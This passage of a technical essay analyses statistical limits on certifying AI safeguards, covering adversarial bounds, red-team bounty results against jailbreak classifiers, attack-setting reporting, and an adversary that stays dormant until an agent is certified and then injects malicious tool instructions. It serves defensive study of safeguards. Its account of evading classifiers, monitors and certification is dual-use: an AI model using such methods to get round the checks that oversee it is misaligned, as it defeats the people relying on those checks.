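Limited precision helps less when a company fits a flexible classifier to the sampled log. A linear probe can act as a threshold along any direction in the activations, so its Littlestone dimension is also infinite if the activations can be any real numbers. Rounding makes the dimension finite but may leave it very large. A classifier that reads the text itself also has more possible inputs than the construction requires, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives $10^{500}$ prompts of 100 tokens.

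Nobody has a practical way to compute the Littlestone dimension of such a classifier. Spelda and Stritecky's *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety* (2025) cites a proof that no algorithm can approximate it to within a constant factor in polynomial time, even with a complete table of every classifier's verdict on every item. The proof relies on a standard but unproven assumption about the difficulty of certain logic problems. The base-2 logarithm of the number of classifiers is an upper limit on the Littlestone dimension, as it is on the VC dimension, but for a large model it is far too high to be useful.

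Spelda and Stritecky argue that this difficulty may help defenders, since attackers can't compute the number of mistakes either and so can't predictably break a model's safety training. That seems too optimistic for a safeguard. The dimension describes how many mistakes an ideal adversary could force in the worst case, and an attacker who wants one harmful answer doesn't need to know it.

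## Guarantees against a limited adversary

A random sample of harmful items can bound an attacker's success rate only if something limits what the attacker can send, for instance to a certain range of items or to small edits. The formulas for such limits are mostly short, but evidence that real attackers stay within the limits is harder to find.

### Attackers who stay near the tested distribution

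Suppose that no harmful item is more than $M$ times as likely under the attacker's distribution $A$ as under $D_H$. The attacker can then multiply the weight of each missed item by at most $M$, so

$$p_A=\sum_{x\text{ passes}}A(x)\;\le\;M\sum_{x\text{ passes}}D_H(x)=Mp.$$

If the tested rate is at most 0.1%, the attacker's success rate is at most 1% for $M=10$. For $M=1{,}000$ the limit is 100%, so it guarantees nothing. To guarantee a success rate of at most 0.1%, testers would need about 30,000 harmful items for $M=10$ and 3 million for $M=1{,}000$, with no misses in either case.

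The previous section's attacker, who uses only one subtype making up 1% of $D_H$, is a special case with $M=100$, so the bound is 10%. A clean result on the roughly 30 test items of that subtype gives almost the same bound, but the density-ratio bound covers every such subtype at once, including ones nobody thought of during the test. If testers instead computed separate bounds for 100 subtypes with 30 items each, and wanted all of them to hold together with 95% confidence, each bound would rise to 22%. Testers should write more items for any subtype that particularly worries them.

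$M$ describes attackers, so testing the safeguard can't measure it. In one case, though, a query limit gives a value for $M$. If an attacker draws $N$ items from $D_H$ and picks one by any rule, even after seeing the safeguard's answers, each item is at most $N$ times as likely to be picked as it is to come up in a single draw. A limit of ten attempts therefore gives $M=10$, but only if the attacker doesn't edit the items or get more attempts by opening more accounts.

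Testers can use logs to detect that an assumed $M$ is too small, but not to confirm that it is large enough for future attackers. If a disguise makes up 1% of $D_H$ and 40% of an attacker's queries, $M$ is at least 40. If an attacker uses a disguise that $D_H$ never produces, $M$ is infinite. Testers can reduce the $M$ they need by giving likely attacks more weight in the test distribution. If the 1% disguise made up 20% of $D_H$ instead, $M=5$ would be enough even for an attacker who used nothing else.

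Smoothed online learning extends the density limit to adaptive adversaries. The attacker may choose a new distribution before every query, using all earlier answers, but each distribution may be at most $M$ times as dense as one fixed distribution, here $D_H$. Each query then gets past a frozen safeguard with probability at most $Mp$, regardless of what happened before. The chance of any success in $N$ queries is at most $NMp$. With $p=0.001\%$, $M=10$ and 100 queries, this bound is 1%.

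The density limit also helps if a company chooses its settings from data that attackers have shaped. A finite VC dimension is then enough, whereas the company would otherwise need a finite Littlestone dimension. This is because the attacker's queries behave like a selection from a larger random sample. If we draw items from $D_H$ and keep each item $x$ with probability $A(x)/(M\,D_H(x))$, one draw in $M$ survives on average, and the survivor has exactly the attacker's distribution. With $M=10$, 120 draws per query produce at least one survivor for every one of 3,000 queries with a probability of about 99%.

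The 3,000 adaptive queries therefore lie among 360,000 independent draws from $D_H$, on which a single threshold can produce at most 360,001 patterns. Error bounds depend on the logarithm of the number of patterns, so $M$ has only a mild effect on them. The halving attack from the previous section also fails. With $M=1{,}000$, the attacker must spread each query over a range that holds at least 0.1% of $D_H$, and the tenth halving would take the range below that limit.

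Real attackers can easily violate this assumption. An attacker who finds one working prompt and keeps reusing it puts all the probability on that prompt, which no useful value of $M$ allows.

### Attackers who can make only small changes

A different restriction limits how far an attacker can alter an item. Ray studies this for a judge that checks each action of an AI agent. The attacker knows the judge's scoring function and threshold, and may change the judge's input by up to a fixed budget. The action, its effect and its correct label stay the same. The robustness margin $\eta$ is the largest increase in the miss rate that such changes can cause.

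Suppose the agent takes $H$ steps and the team wants the chance of an unsafe episode to be at most $\delta$. With conformal calibration on unaltered violations, the team can hold the miss rate at each step to $\delta/H$. The attacker adds at most $\eta$ per step, and summing over the steps gives Ray's theorem:

$$\Pr[\text{unsafe episode}]\le\min(1,\;\delta+H\eta).$$

Here $\eta$ must be the largest margin across all thresholds, because the calibrated threshold depends on the sample. Like other conformal guarantees, this one holds on average over calibration samples.

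For $\delta=5\%$ and $H=20$, each step can have a miss rate of at most 0.25%. If the team knows that $\eta$ is below 0.25%, it can restore the 5% guarantee by calibrating each step to $0.25\%-\eta$.

| Margin $\eta$ | Bound after ordinary calibration | Per-step limit that restores 5% | Fewest violations needed to calibrate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.25% | 399 |
| 0.1% | 7% | 0.15% | 666 |
| 0.2% | 9% | 0.05% | 1,999 |
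| 0.25% | 10% | none | none suffices |
| 5% | 100% | none | none suffices |

Measured margins can be far larger than 0.25%. Ray applied one fixed manipulation to 35 violations and measured the change in miss rate for 11 judges, each with a threshold of 0.5. The miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11. For the other three, the confidence intervals for the change included zero.

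Ray's recalibration theorem requires a margin below 0.25% at every threshold. If the estimated increase of 20 points at one threshold is roughly right, the theorem can't be used to prove a recalibrated threshold safe against attackers who can make this change. The experiment doesn't settle whether such a threshold is actually safe. Other changes within the same budget might do more damage, but the judge may also be much less vulnerable at a stricter threshold, since the margin falls to zero at a threshold that blocks everything.

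A stricter threshold also blocks more benign items. If an attacker can give harmful items any score that benign items receive, the only way to reduce the miss rate to zero is to block everything.

For a frozen safeguard, testers need the margin only at the thresholds it uses. If the allowed changes form a short list, testers can try every one. With 100 possible rewrites of each harmful item, the running example requires 300,000 runs, plus 3,000 for the originals. As with templates, testers count an item as missed if any version gets through, so the sample size is still 3,000. If no version gets through, the usual formula bounds $p+\eta$ at 0.10%.

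If the attacker can also concentrate on certain items, the bound becomes $M(p+\eta)$, or 1% for $M=10$. Under the unanimous-pass rule, a single version of the item must get past every layer, so $p+\eta$ is no larger for the whole safeguard than for its best layer.

Free-form edits soon become too numerous to enumerate. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{50}$ ways to fill ten inserted positions. A search for successful attacks that cannot cover them all gives only a lower bound on $\eta$, as Ray acknowledges, but the guarantee needs an upper bound.

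### Training classifiers to withstand changes

Builders can also try to make the margin small during training. In robust learning theory, each item comes with a set of allowed changes, and a classifier is right on the item only if it is right on all of them. Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, define the adversarial VC dimension as the largest number of labelled items on which a family can produce every pattern of right and wrong answers under attack. If this dimension is $d$, a learner that minimises the error under attack on its sample comes within $\varepsilon$ of the family's best, with probability at least $1-\delta$, after at most

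$$C\,\frac{d\log(d/\varepsilon)+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

examples, where the theorem leaves the constant $C$ unspecified.

Cullina and colleagues show that the VC dimension of half-spaces stays the same when an attacker can move each point a limited distance. A linear probe on 4,096 activations therefore still has dimension 4,097. For harmful items, this is because moving the activations a limited distance lowers the probe's score by at most a fixed amount, so the worst attack has the same effect as raising the threshold that much. Testers can measure a frozen probe's false-pass rate under such attacks by raising the threshold by this amount and counting misses as usual. However, attackers edit text, and a limit on edits does not give a known limit on how far the activations move.

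Cullina and colleagues construct other families whose adversarial VC dimension is far larger or far smaller than the ordinary one. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, give an example where it is far larger, which is easy to picture as a set of safeguards. For every subset of $m$ harmful items, the family has one classifier that blocks everything except a single altered version of each item in the subset. These exceptions are the classifier's holes, and no two classifiers share a hole.

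The ordinary VC dimension of this family is at most 1. For any two inputs, either one classifier has holes at both or none does, so at least one of the four patterns is missing. Under attack, however, the family can be wrong on any subset of the $m$ items, so its adversarial VC dimension is at least $m$.

Montasser and colleagues use this construction to show that a learner that must pick one classifier from a family can fail even when another classifier in the family makes no errors. For every sample size, there is such a family, with VC dimension at most 1, and a distribution for which, with probability at least 1/7, the learner's pick has an error rate above 1/8 under attack.

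In this example, no two classifiers miss the same altered version, so any two combined under the unanimous-pass rule block every altered version. The second layer adds no false positives only because the example contains no benign items. More generally, Montasser and colleagues prove that every family with a finite VC dimension is learnable under attack, whatever the allowed changes, if the learner is "improper", meaning it may output a classifier from outside the family. The number of training examples their proof requires can grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

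Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, reduces this to linear growth with a simple procedure. The learner draws many random samples, with replacement, from its $n$ training items. It fits a classifier to each sample so that the classifier makes as few errors as possible under attack, and then takes a majority vote. If some classifier in the family makes no errors under attack, the vote's error under attack is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most

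$$O\!\left(\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right),$$

where $d$ is the ordinary VC dimension. The proof shows that, for most items, even the worst allowed change fools only a small share of the fitted classifiers. Each classifier may have holes, but rarely in the same place as most of the others.

The number of classifiers in the vote depends on the dual VC dimension, which is the VC dimension of the family after items and classifiers swap roles. It equals $d$ for half-spaces but can be as large as $2^{d+1}-1$. Montasser also shows that for some families, any learner that fits fewer classifiers than the dual dimension will, with probability at least one third, have an error above 20% under attack, however many examples it has. Without an attacker, a majority vote of three classifiers is enough to learn at the best possible rate.

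These theorems explain why combining classifiers can help against small changes, but they don't certify a safeguard. They assume attackers start from independent draws from the training distribution. The linear bound also requires a family that contains a perfect classifier. Without one, the bound on the gap between the learned classifier's error and the lowest error in the family shrinks only at roughly $1/\sqrt n$. Finding the classifier with the fewest errors under attack is also difficult, and the usual training methods only approximate it. Even if the hidden constant were 1, a linear probe on 4,096 activations would need about 4 million training examples for an error bound of 0.1%.

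### Abstaining on unfamiliar items

A safeguard can also abstain from classifying items that are unlike its training data. It then needs no limit on what attackers send, but it blocks some benign items only because they are unusual.

Goldwasser and colleagues analysed this idea in 2020. In their model, as Montasser describes it, the learner has labelled items from one distribution and unlabelled items from a second, which may be arbitrary. The learner aims to make few errors on the second distribution while rarely abstaining on the first.

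Abstention can work against an adaptive attacker when the classifier uses a single threshold. Suppose every harmful item scores higher than every benign one, and reviewers reveal the correct label after each exchange. The safeguard can then avoid all wrong decisions, whatever the attacker sends, by passing items that score no higher than some known benign item, blocking those that score at least as high as some known harmful item, and abstaining on those in between.

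Attackers can't increase abstentions on ordinary items either, because every labelled item that falls in the gap shrinks it, whoever sent it. An ordinary item can fall in the gap only if it is the highest-scoring benign item or the lowest-scoring harmful one among the ordinary items so far. The chance of this is at most $2/t$ for the $t$-th ordinary item, so the expected number of abstentions over 33,000 ordinary items is at most about 21.

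*Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) studies this kind of learner for more general families of classifiers, building on work by Goel and colleagues. The learner is penalized for every wrong decision but only for abstentions on ordinary items, because otherwise an attacker could increase the penalty without limit. If the learner knows the distribution of ordinary items, the bounds depend on the VC dimension instead of the Littlestone dimension. Much of this theory assumes that some classifier in the family fits every label, though Heinzler also proves guarantees for a single threshold when some labels are random errors. No real safeguard has scores that separate the two groups perfectly, so the figure of 21 abstentions is far too optimistic.

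Testers can measure how many false blocks abstaining adds. Suppose the safeguard in the running example treats abstentions as blocks and abstains on an additional 1% of benign items. Its wrong blocks rise from 30 to 330 in 30,000, and the upper bound on the false-block rate rises from 0.14% to about 1.2%. This bound applies only to benign traffic that resembles the test set. The safeguard may block people much more often if they write in a rare language or ask about a new software library.

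Abstention also can't stop attacks that look ordinary. In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) use cryptography to construct learning tasks in which attackers can generate queries that cause many errors, yet no defender within a stated computing budget can tell these queries from ordinary data. The attacker needs less computation than the defender. Głuch and colleagues also prove that tasks with a bounded VC dimension always have a defence that either keeps the error low or detects the attack. For a large language-model classifier, the known upper bounds on the VC dimension are too high for that result to be useful in practice.

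### Proving that a region contains no misses

Formal verification could supply the upper limit on $\eta$ that attack searches can't. A verifier proves that a classifier blocks every point in a region, rather than trying examples. For text, it is unclear which region to choose, and proofs about a full language model quickly become too imprecise to be useful.

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) avoid both problems by examining only the last step of a classifier, which takes a weighted sum of the final activations and converts it into a score. They trained three classifiers of toxic text, based on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded the activations for 10,000 toxic statements. They drew either one large box around all these activations or several smaller boxes around clusters of them.

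The lowest score in a box is easy to compute. If activation $i$ ranges from $l_i$ to $u_i$ and has weight $w_i$, the lowest weighted sum is

$$z_{\min}=\sum_i\min(w_il_i,\;w_iu_i)+b,$$

where $b$ is a constant. If the score at $z_{\min}$ is above the threshold, the classifier blocks everything in the box. Otherwise the box contains a hole. Kezins and colleagues found a hole in every arrangement of boxes for all three classifiers, even with a threshold low enough to catch every harmful item in their evaluation set.

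Kezins and colleagues couldn't recover any prompts from the holes they found, so their result doesn't show that an attacker could reach them. The lowest-scoring corner of a box combines the worst value of every activation, and real text may never produce that combination. Suppose that 4,096 activations each add an independent amount to the sum, uniformly distributed between $-1$ and 1. The sum will rarely be more than about 110 from its average of 0, but at the worst corner of the box it is $-4{,}096$.

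Even a proof that a box had no hole would have covered only the statements inside it. For the Llama classifier, a single box built from 9,900 toxic statements contained only 23 of the 100 that the researchers had held out.

The researchers also modelled the harmful activations as a mixture of bell-shaped clusters and computed the probability that a point drawn from each cluster scores above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced the two errors, their certified coverage was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These certificates apply only to random draws from the fitted clusters, so they don't cover an attacker who searches for unlikely points.

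### Finite risk over unlimited use

If a frozen safeguard has any false-pass rate above zero, the expected number of misses grows without limit as harmful attempts continue. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that making a classifier stricter over time can't prevent this while keeping the classifier useful. His theorem concerns gates that decide whether an AI system may adopt a proposed change to its own parameters, but the mathematics can be stated for safeguards.

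Let $p_n$ and $q_n$ be the false-pass and false-block rates at step $n$. Scrivens asks for two things: the sum of all the $p_n$ must be finite, and the sum of all the $1-q_n$, the shares of benign items that pass, must be infinite. Suppose that benign items are never more than $M$ times as dense as harmful ones in the features that the gate examines. By the density-ratio argument,

$$1-q_n\le Mp_n.$$

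If the $p_n$ sum to 1 and $M=1{,}000$, the passing shares sum to at most 1,000. With one benign item per step, the gate would let through an expected total of at most 1,000 benign items, however long it runs.

Scrivens replaces the fixed $M$ with a weaker condition, a finite Rényi divergence, which limits an average of a power of the density ratio. The inequality becomes $1-q_n\le Cp_n^{\beta}$ with $\beta<1$. The total passing share is still finite if $p_n$ falls at least as fast as $1/n^s$ for some $s>1$ and the divergence condition is strong enough to give $\beta s>1$.

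The conclusion depends on several assumptions, and a request filter may violate them:

- The distributions must overlap, so that harmful items can occur wherever benign items do. If some requests are always harmless, a gate can pass exactly those forever with no misses. A short list of approved questions would satisfy both of Scrivens's conditions.
- The divergence must be finite. If benign items become vastly more common than harmful ones in some region, the gate can pass items there at very little risk, and the inequality no longer applies.
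- The risk must fall quickly enough. For a schedule such as $1/(n\ln^2 n)$, whose sum is also finite, Scrivens concedes that the best classifier may meet both conditions.
- The two distributions must stay the same, or change only within stated limits. Attackers change theirs, and a new layer gives the safeguard new features.
- The gate must examine continuous parameters. Scrivens leaves discrete spaces to future work, and text is discrete.

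Scrivens also gives a limit for a finite number of steps. If the scores of safe and unsafe changes follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, a classifier can accept at most about 87 safe changes over a million steps with a total risk of 1. Under the same bell-curve model, a safeguard with a false-pass rate of 0.2% and a false-block rate of 0.1% would have a separation of about six standard deviations. By the same calculation, it could pass about 89% of benign items. The limit therefore depends strongly on the separation, although real scores may not follow bell curves so far into the tails.

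*Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) tested 18 classifier gates on a simulated robot controller with 240 parameters, and all 18 failed the two conditions. This adds little support for the theorem because most of the gates were fixed classifiers, and any fixed classifier with a positive error rate accumulates unlimited risk. One gate that was retrained during the run reduced its average false-pass rate to 2%, but it accepted only 1% of safe changes.

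He proposes instead to accept a change only if the new parameters lie within a proven safe distance of parameters already known to be safe. Nobody has an equivalent safe distance for free-form requests. A company can still cap its total risk over a limited period. If it expects a million harmful attempts and will accept one miss on average, the false-pass rate must be at most 0.0001%. To certify that rate with 95% confidence, the safeguard must catch about 3 million harmful test items without a miss, and the result holds only if the attempts resemble the test items.

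## Reading red-team results and monitoring after release

Developers also pay people to break their safeguards. Human attackers change their approach after a refusal, which a fixed test set can't do, so their results are more relevant to adaptive adversaries. The results are usually counts, such as 13 successful attacks in 695,000 queries. Such a count looks like an error rate, but it describes only the queries made in that test.

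### Anthropic's two studies

In 2025, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype that had an input classifier and an output classifier, either of which could block an exchange. They offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. Participants had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got all ten answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

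If red-teamers make no discoveries in 3,000 hours, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one discovery per 1,000 hours. This bound assumes that every hour has the same chance of success, and it applies only to people with skills and incentives similar to the red-teamers'. Even if those conditions hold, 10,000 people working for an hour each could be expected to make up to ten discoveries.

The red-team result comes from the prototype, which refused far more requests than later versions. Sharma and colleagues then trained new classifiers and tested them with automated attacks. The new classifiers raised refusals on live Claude.ai traffic by 0.38 percentage points, so that figure does not apply to the prototype.

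In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues compared four designs, starting with their rebuild of the 2025 design. They counted a "high-risk vulnerability" when a single attack got answers to more than five of eight target questions and each of those answers scored at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's. The table adds exact 95% Poisson intervals to their counts.

| Design | When it blocks | Vulnerabilities | Queries | Per thousand queries (95% interval) | Live queries refused |
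|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | Either flags | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 (0.010 to 0.032) | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading request and answer together | It flags | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 (0.001 to 0.032) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Both stages flag | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 (0.003 to 0.021) | 0.036% |
| Final system, a probe followed by a classifier | The probe flags and the weighted score is high | 1 | about 198,000 | 0.005 (0.0001 to 0.028) | 0.050% |

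The final system's architecture explains little of the fall in refusal rate from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. The rebuilt 2025 design already refused only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one. The final design mainly saved compute, using about 3.5% as much as the rebuilt design.

### How much the counts differ

If discoveries occur independently at a constant rate, the number $k$ in one campaign follows a Poisson distribution, which the binomial approaches when events are rare. The exact 95% interval for the expected number runs from

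$$\tfrac12\chi^2_{0.025}(2k)\quad\text{to}\quad\tfrac12\chi^2_{0.975}(2k+2),$$

where $\chi^2_a(d)$ is the $a$ quantile of the chi-squared distribution with $d$ degrees of freedom. For 13 discoveries this is 6.9 to 22.2, and for two it is 0.24 to 7.2. Dividing by 695 and 226 gives the rates per thousand queries in the table.

The single classifier's observed rate is less than half that of the rebuilt 2025 design, but its interval covers almost all of that design's interval. A direct comparison is also inconclusive. The two campaigns produced 15 discoveries in total, and the single classifier received 24.5% of the queries. If both designs were equally vulnerable, the single classifier would account for two or fewer of the 15 discoveries about 25% of the time. The corresponding probability for the final system and the rebuilt design is about 15%.

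The three newer designs together had 8 discoveries in 993,000 queries. If they were no better than the rebuilt design, a split at least this favourable to them would occur about 4.5% of the time. That is some evidence of improvement, though grouping the designs after seeing the counts weakens it.

All these calculations treat queries as independent. One person's variations on an idea tend to succeed or fail together, as near-copies in a test set do, so the intervals are too narrow.

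The campaigns also differed in their rules. For the last two designs, Cunningham and colleagues stopped deducting participants' credits for queries, gave them sample questions with scoring rubrics, raised the top reward to $35,000 and replaced four of the eight target questions. Participants may send more queries per idea when queries use no credits, which would lower the discovery rate even if the safeguard stayed the same. The sample questions, rubrics and larger rewards may raise it.

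### Why discoveries per query are not a false-pass rate

The red-team rate divides the number of successful methods by the number of queries, most of which were failed attempts or experiments. A false-pass rate would count only individual harmful exchanges.

To count as high-risk, a vulnerability had to yield answers to at least six questions. The 13 high-risk vulnerabilities represent at least 78 harmful answers, or 0.11 per thousand queries, compared with 0.019 when each vulnerability is counted once. Even the higher figure doesn't estimate the false-pass rate, because it leaves out attacks that yielded answers to five questions or fewer, and its denominator includes queries that never produced anything harmful.

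The safeguard's decisions also affect the denominator. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused by the classifiers, to exclude people using the programme for other purposes. A stricter safeguard puts more users above that threshold, so the query count can rise even if people send the same queries. The count could also leave out someone whose attack rarely triggered the classifiers.

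To estimate a false-pass rate from a campaign, testers would have to label every exchange and calculate the fraction of harmful ones that got through. This rate would describe only these participants' harmful exchanges and wouldn't bound a new attacker's success rate.

A single successful attack, by contrast, proves without any statistical assumptions that a vulnerability exists. It can also show that the fault lies outside the classifiers. In Sharma and colleagues' programme, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a software error that a test of the classifiers alone would have missed. The error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

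### What refusals on live traffic measure

Live traffic provides a large sample, but it is unlabelled. The refusal rate includes correct blocks, so it normally gives only an upper limit on the false-block rate.

How close the refusal rate is to the false-block rate depends on the share of refused queries that are harmful. Suppose a safeguard refuses 0.05% of queries. If reviewers find that 40% of a random sample of those refusals were correct, the false-block rate is about 0.03%. If only 5% were correct, it is nearly 0.05%. The final system's higher refusal rate, 0.050% against the cascade's 0.036%, therefore doesn't prove that it blocks more harmless requests. It might be blocking more harmful ones, or the traffic might have changed.

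Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.050% in a December 2025 shadow deployment, in which the classifiers scored live traffic without affecting it. This avoids the distortion caused by users rewording blocked requests or giving up.

### Who is searching

In 569,000 queries against the two-stage cascade, no participant in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that answered all eight questions in detail. The upper bound on the rate of such jailbreaks is therefore about 0.005 per thousand queries. This bound doesn't apply to experts outside the programme, who weren't part of the sampled group. Such experts did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, though Cunningham and colleagues say this took substantial effort and automated tools.

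*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the search method has a similar effect. For the two susceptible models, expert guidance found roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks as random search. The ranking of two systems can also depend on the method and the field. With expert guidance, the number of biological universal jailbreaks fell from ten for Grok 4.3 to zero for Grok 4.5, but random search found more universal jailbreaks overall for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4.3. The leaderboard calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one field, so its counts aren't comparable with Anthropic's.

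The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has instead reported how long its testers take to find a jailbreak. The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the institute's first public overview, published in December 2025, as covering two years of testing. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. Every system they tested was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

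Search time reflects an attacker's effort better than discoveries per query does, but it is just as uncertain when discoveries are few. If each of the two times came from one discovery and search times followed an exponential distribution, a 40-fold ratio would have a 95% interval of about 1 to 1,600. Repeated searches by several independent teams would narrow the interval.

The AI Security Institute says that its biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks. This count shows that skilled outsiders could find many vulnerabilities, but readers can't convert it into a rate without knowing how much effort each discovery took.

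### One attack with many settings

Automated attacks are easier to repeat than human ones, but the results depend on how testers configure them. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose reporting the results for every setting tested, along with two summary figures. Union coverage is the share of harmful prompts that succeed under at least one setting. The variant sensitivity measure compares the best setting with the average:

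$$\frac{\text{best success rate}-\text{mean success rate}}{\text{best success rate}}.$$

It is 0 when all settings do equally well and close to 1 when only one works. The researchers ran two attack methods on 100 harmful prompts against small open models that had no separate classifiers.

| Attack and target | Settings | Mean | Best setting | Union coverage | Variant sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
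| PAIR on Mistral-7B | 9 | 39.7% | 69% | 88% | 0.43 |
| Bijection learning on Mistral-7B | 36 | 15.9% | 81% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Bijection learning on Llama-3.1-8B | 36 | 2.7% | 17% | 43% | 0.84 |

A defender who knew only the best setting's 17% for Llama would miss 26 prompts that succeeded under other settings. The average would be even more misleading, because an attacker doesn't have to choose a setting at random.

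Maple and colleagues conclude that the settings complement each other because they succeed on different prompts. Extra attempts of any kind would produce some of the gain from combining settings. For PAIR with three rounds on Mistral, the three prompt templates succeeded on 53%, 55% and 69% of prompts. If their successes were independent, together they would cover about 93%, slightly more than the 88% observed. To measure how much changing the template contributes, testers could run the best template three times and compare its combined coverage with that 88%.

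Union coverage also rises with the number of settings tried, so a report has to list them. For a fixed list, the ordinary binomial bound applies to union coverage, as it does to missed templates. For Llama, 43 misses in 100 prompts give a 95% upper bound of about 52%, provided the prompts are independent draws. Trying more settings could add misses but not remove any.

The same concern applies to averages over different attacks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) ran eleven known attacks on eight open-weight models, using 264 harmful prompts. Unsafe answers rose from 11.1% without an attack to 18.7% with one. An attacker can try all eleven on the same request, so the relevant success rate may be much higher than 18.7%. However, the automated judges tended to label safe answers as unsafe, which inflates both figures.

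### An adversary that waits for the certificate

Even a tester who reports every setting knows only what attackers did during the test. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) analyses an adversary that can tamper with an AI agent's surroundings, such as the text its tools return, but does nothing until the test is over. In the test, an assessor watches the agent perform tasks and issues a certificate once there is enough evidence that violations are rare.

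Singh assumes that the adversary learns when the certificate is issued, keeps its access afterwards and knows that the assessor can't withdraw the certificate. Until then it stays inactive, so the assessor's data have exactly the same distribution as they would with no adversary. No test can tell the two cases apart, however strict or adaptive it is. Let $S_0$ be the task at which the assessor would certify an unattacked agent, $n$ the total number of tasks and $v$ the chance of a violation when the adversary is active. The expected number of violations after certification is then

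$$J_n=v\,\mathbb E\bigl[\max(n-S_0,\,0)\bigr].$$

Suppose the agent performs 30 tasks and $v$ is 50%. One assessor certifies an unattacked agent after 10 tasks in 80% of assessments and after 20 tasks in the rest. The adversary has 20 or 10 tasks left, so the expected number of violations is

$$0.5\times(0.8\times20+0.2\times10)=9.$$

A second assessor always certifies after 25 tasks, which leaves an expected 2.5 violations. Both assessors certify every unattacked agent, so comparing their pass rates alone would not reveal the difference.

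Waiting longer to certify doesn't solve the problem if the certificate then permits further unwatched use. For $H$ additional tasks, an unattacked violation rate of $p_{\text{clean}}$ and a probability of at least $1-\gamma$ that an unattacked agent gets certified, the adversary adds at least

$$H(v-p_{\text{clean}})(1-\gamma)$$

expected violations. With 100 further tasks, an ordinary rate of 2% and a 95% chance of certification, that is 45.6. A stricter test reduces this number only if it also certifies fewer good agents.

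The certificate can still be valid. It limits how often the assessor certifies an agent whose violation rate is high throughout the assessment, and this adversary keeps its rate low until the assessment ends.

For a request safeguard, testers write the harmful items themselves, so a dormant attacker can't lower the measured false-pass rate. The theorem fits a bounty programme better, because a participant who has a working jailbreak may withhold it until after release, and the organisers then see the same results as if nobody had found it.

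### Testing the waiting strategy

Singh tested the strategy on AgentDojo's simulated banking tasks. An agent first completed between 9 and 16 tasks without interference and received a certificate. Starting from each of 48 such histories, Singh ran the same four further tasks twice, with and without malicious instructions in the tool responses. Violations occurred in 96 of 192 attacked tasks and in none of 191 unattacked ones. Another unattacked task timed out, and Singh counted it as a violation. Singh estimated that the attacks added 1.98 violations per four tasks, with a 95% interval of 1.67 to 2.29.

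The formula predicts two because the attack worked half the time and there were four tasks. The experiment therefore measures how strong this attack was against one agent. It isn't needed to prove the theorem, which follows from its assumptions.

Hiding the certification date is a possible countermeasure, but an attacker may need little information to get around it. In a second experiment, a language model controlled the attack and saw only a noisy signal of whether the assessment was still running, which was right 80% of the time. On average, the model put the probability that certification had passed at 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards. It caused an average of 2.07 violations in eight unwatched tasks, compared with 1.41 for the same model with a meaningless signal. However, some outcomes were missing, and if all of them had gone against the finding, the difference would no longer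 be clear. A simple program that always started attacking at task 18 caused an average of 1.77 violations.

### Tests that keep running

Because the limit comes from ending observation, Singh proposes continuing to monitor and allowing the assessor to withdraw the certificate. Ordinary confidence bounds don't account for repeated checks, so the assessor needs anytime-valid methods. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys these methods, which measure the evidence against a claim by the money a gambler would have made betting against it.

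Suppose a company claims that, whatever has happened before, the next exchange it reviews has at most a 0.1% chance of being a miss. A hypothetical gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the rate is 1%. Each miss multiplies the money by $1\%/0.1\%=10$, and each exchange without a miss multiplies it by $99\%/99.9\%$, or about 0.991. The company raises an alarm if the money reaches 20. Two misses among the first 179 exchanges are enough to trigger the alarm.

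If the claim is true, the gambler can't expect to gain on any bet. With a claimed limit $p_0$, a bet on rate $r>p_0$ and a true chance $c$ for the next exchange, given everything before it, the expected multiplier is

$$1+\frac{(c-p_0)(r-p_0)}{p_0(1-p_0)}\le1\quad\text{when }c\le p_0.$$

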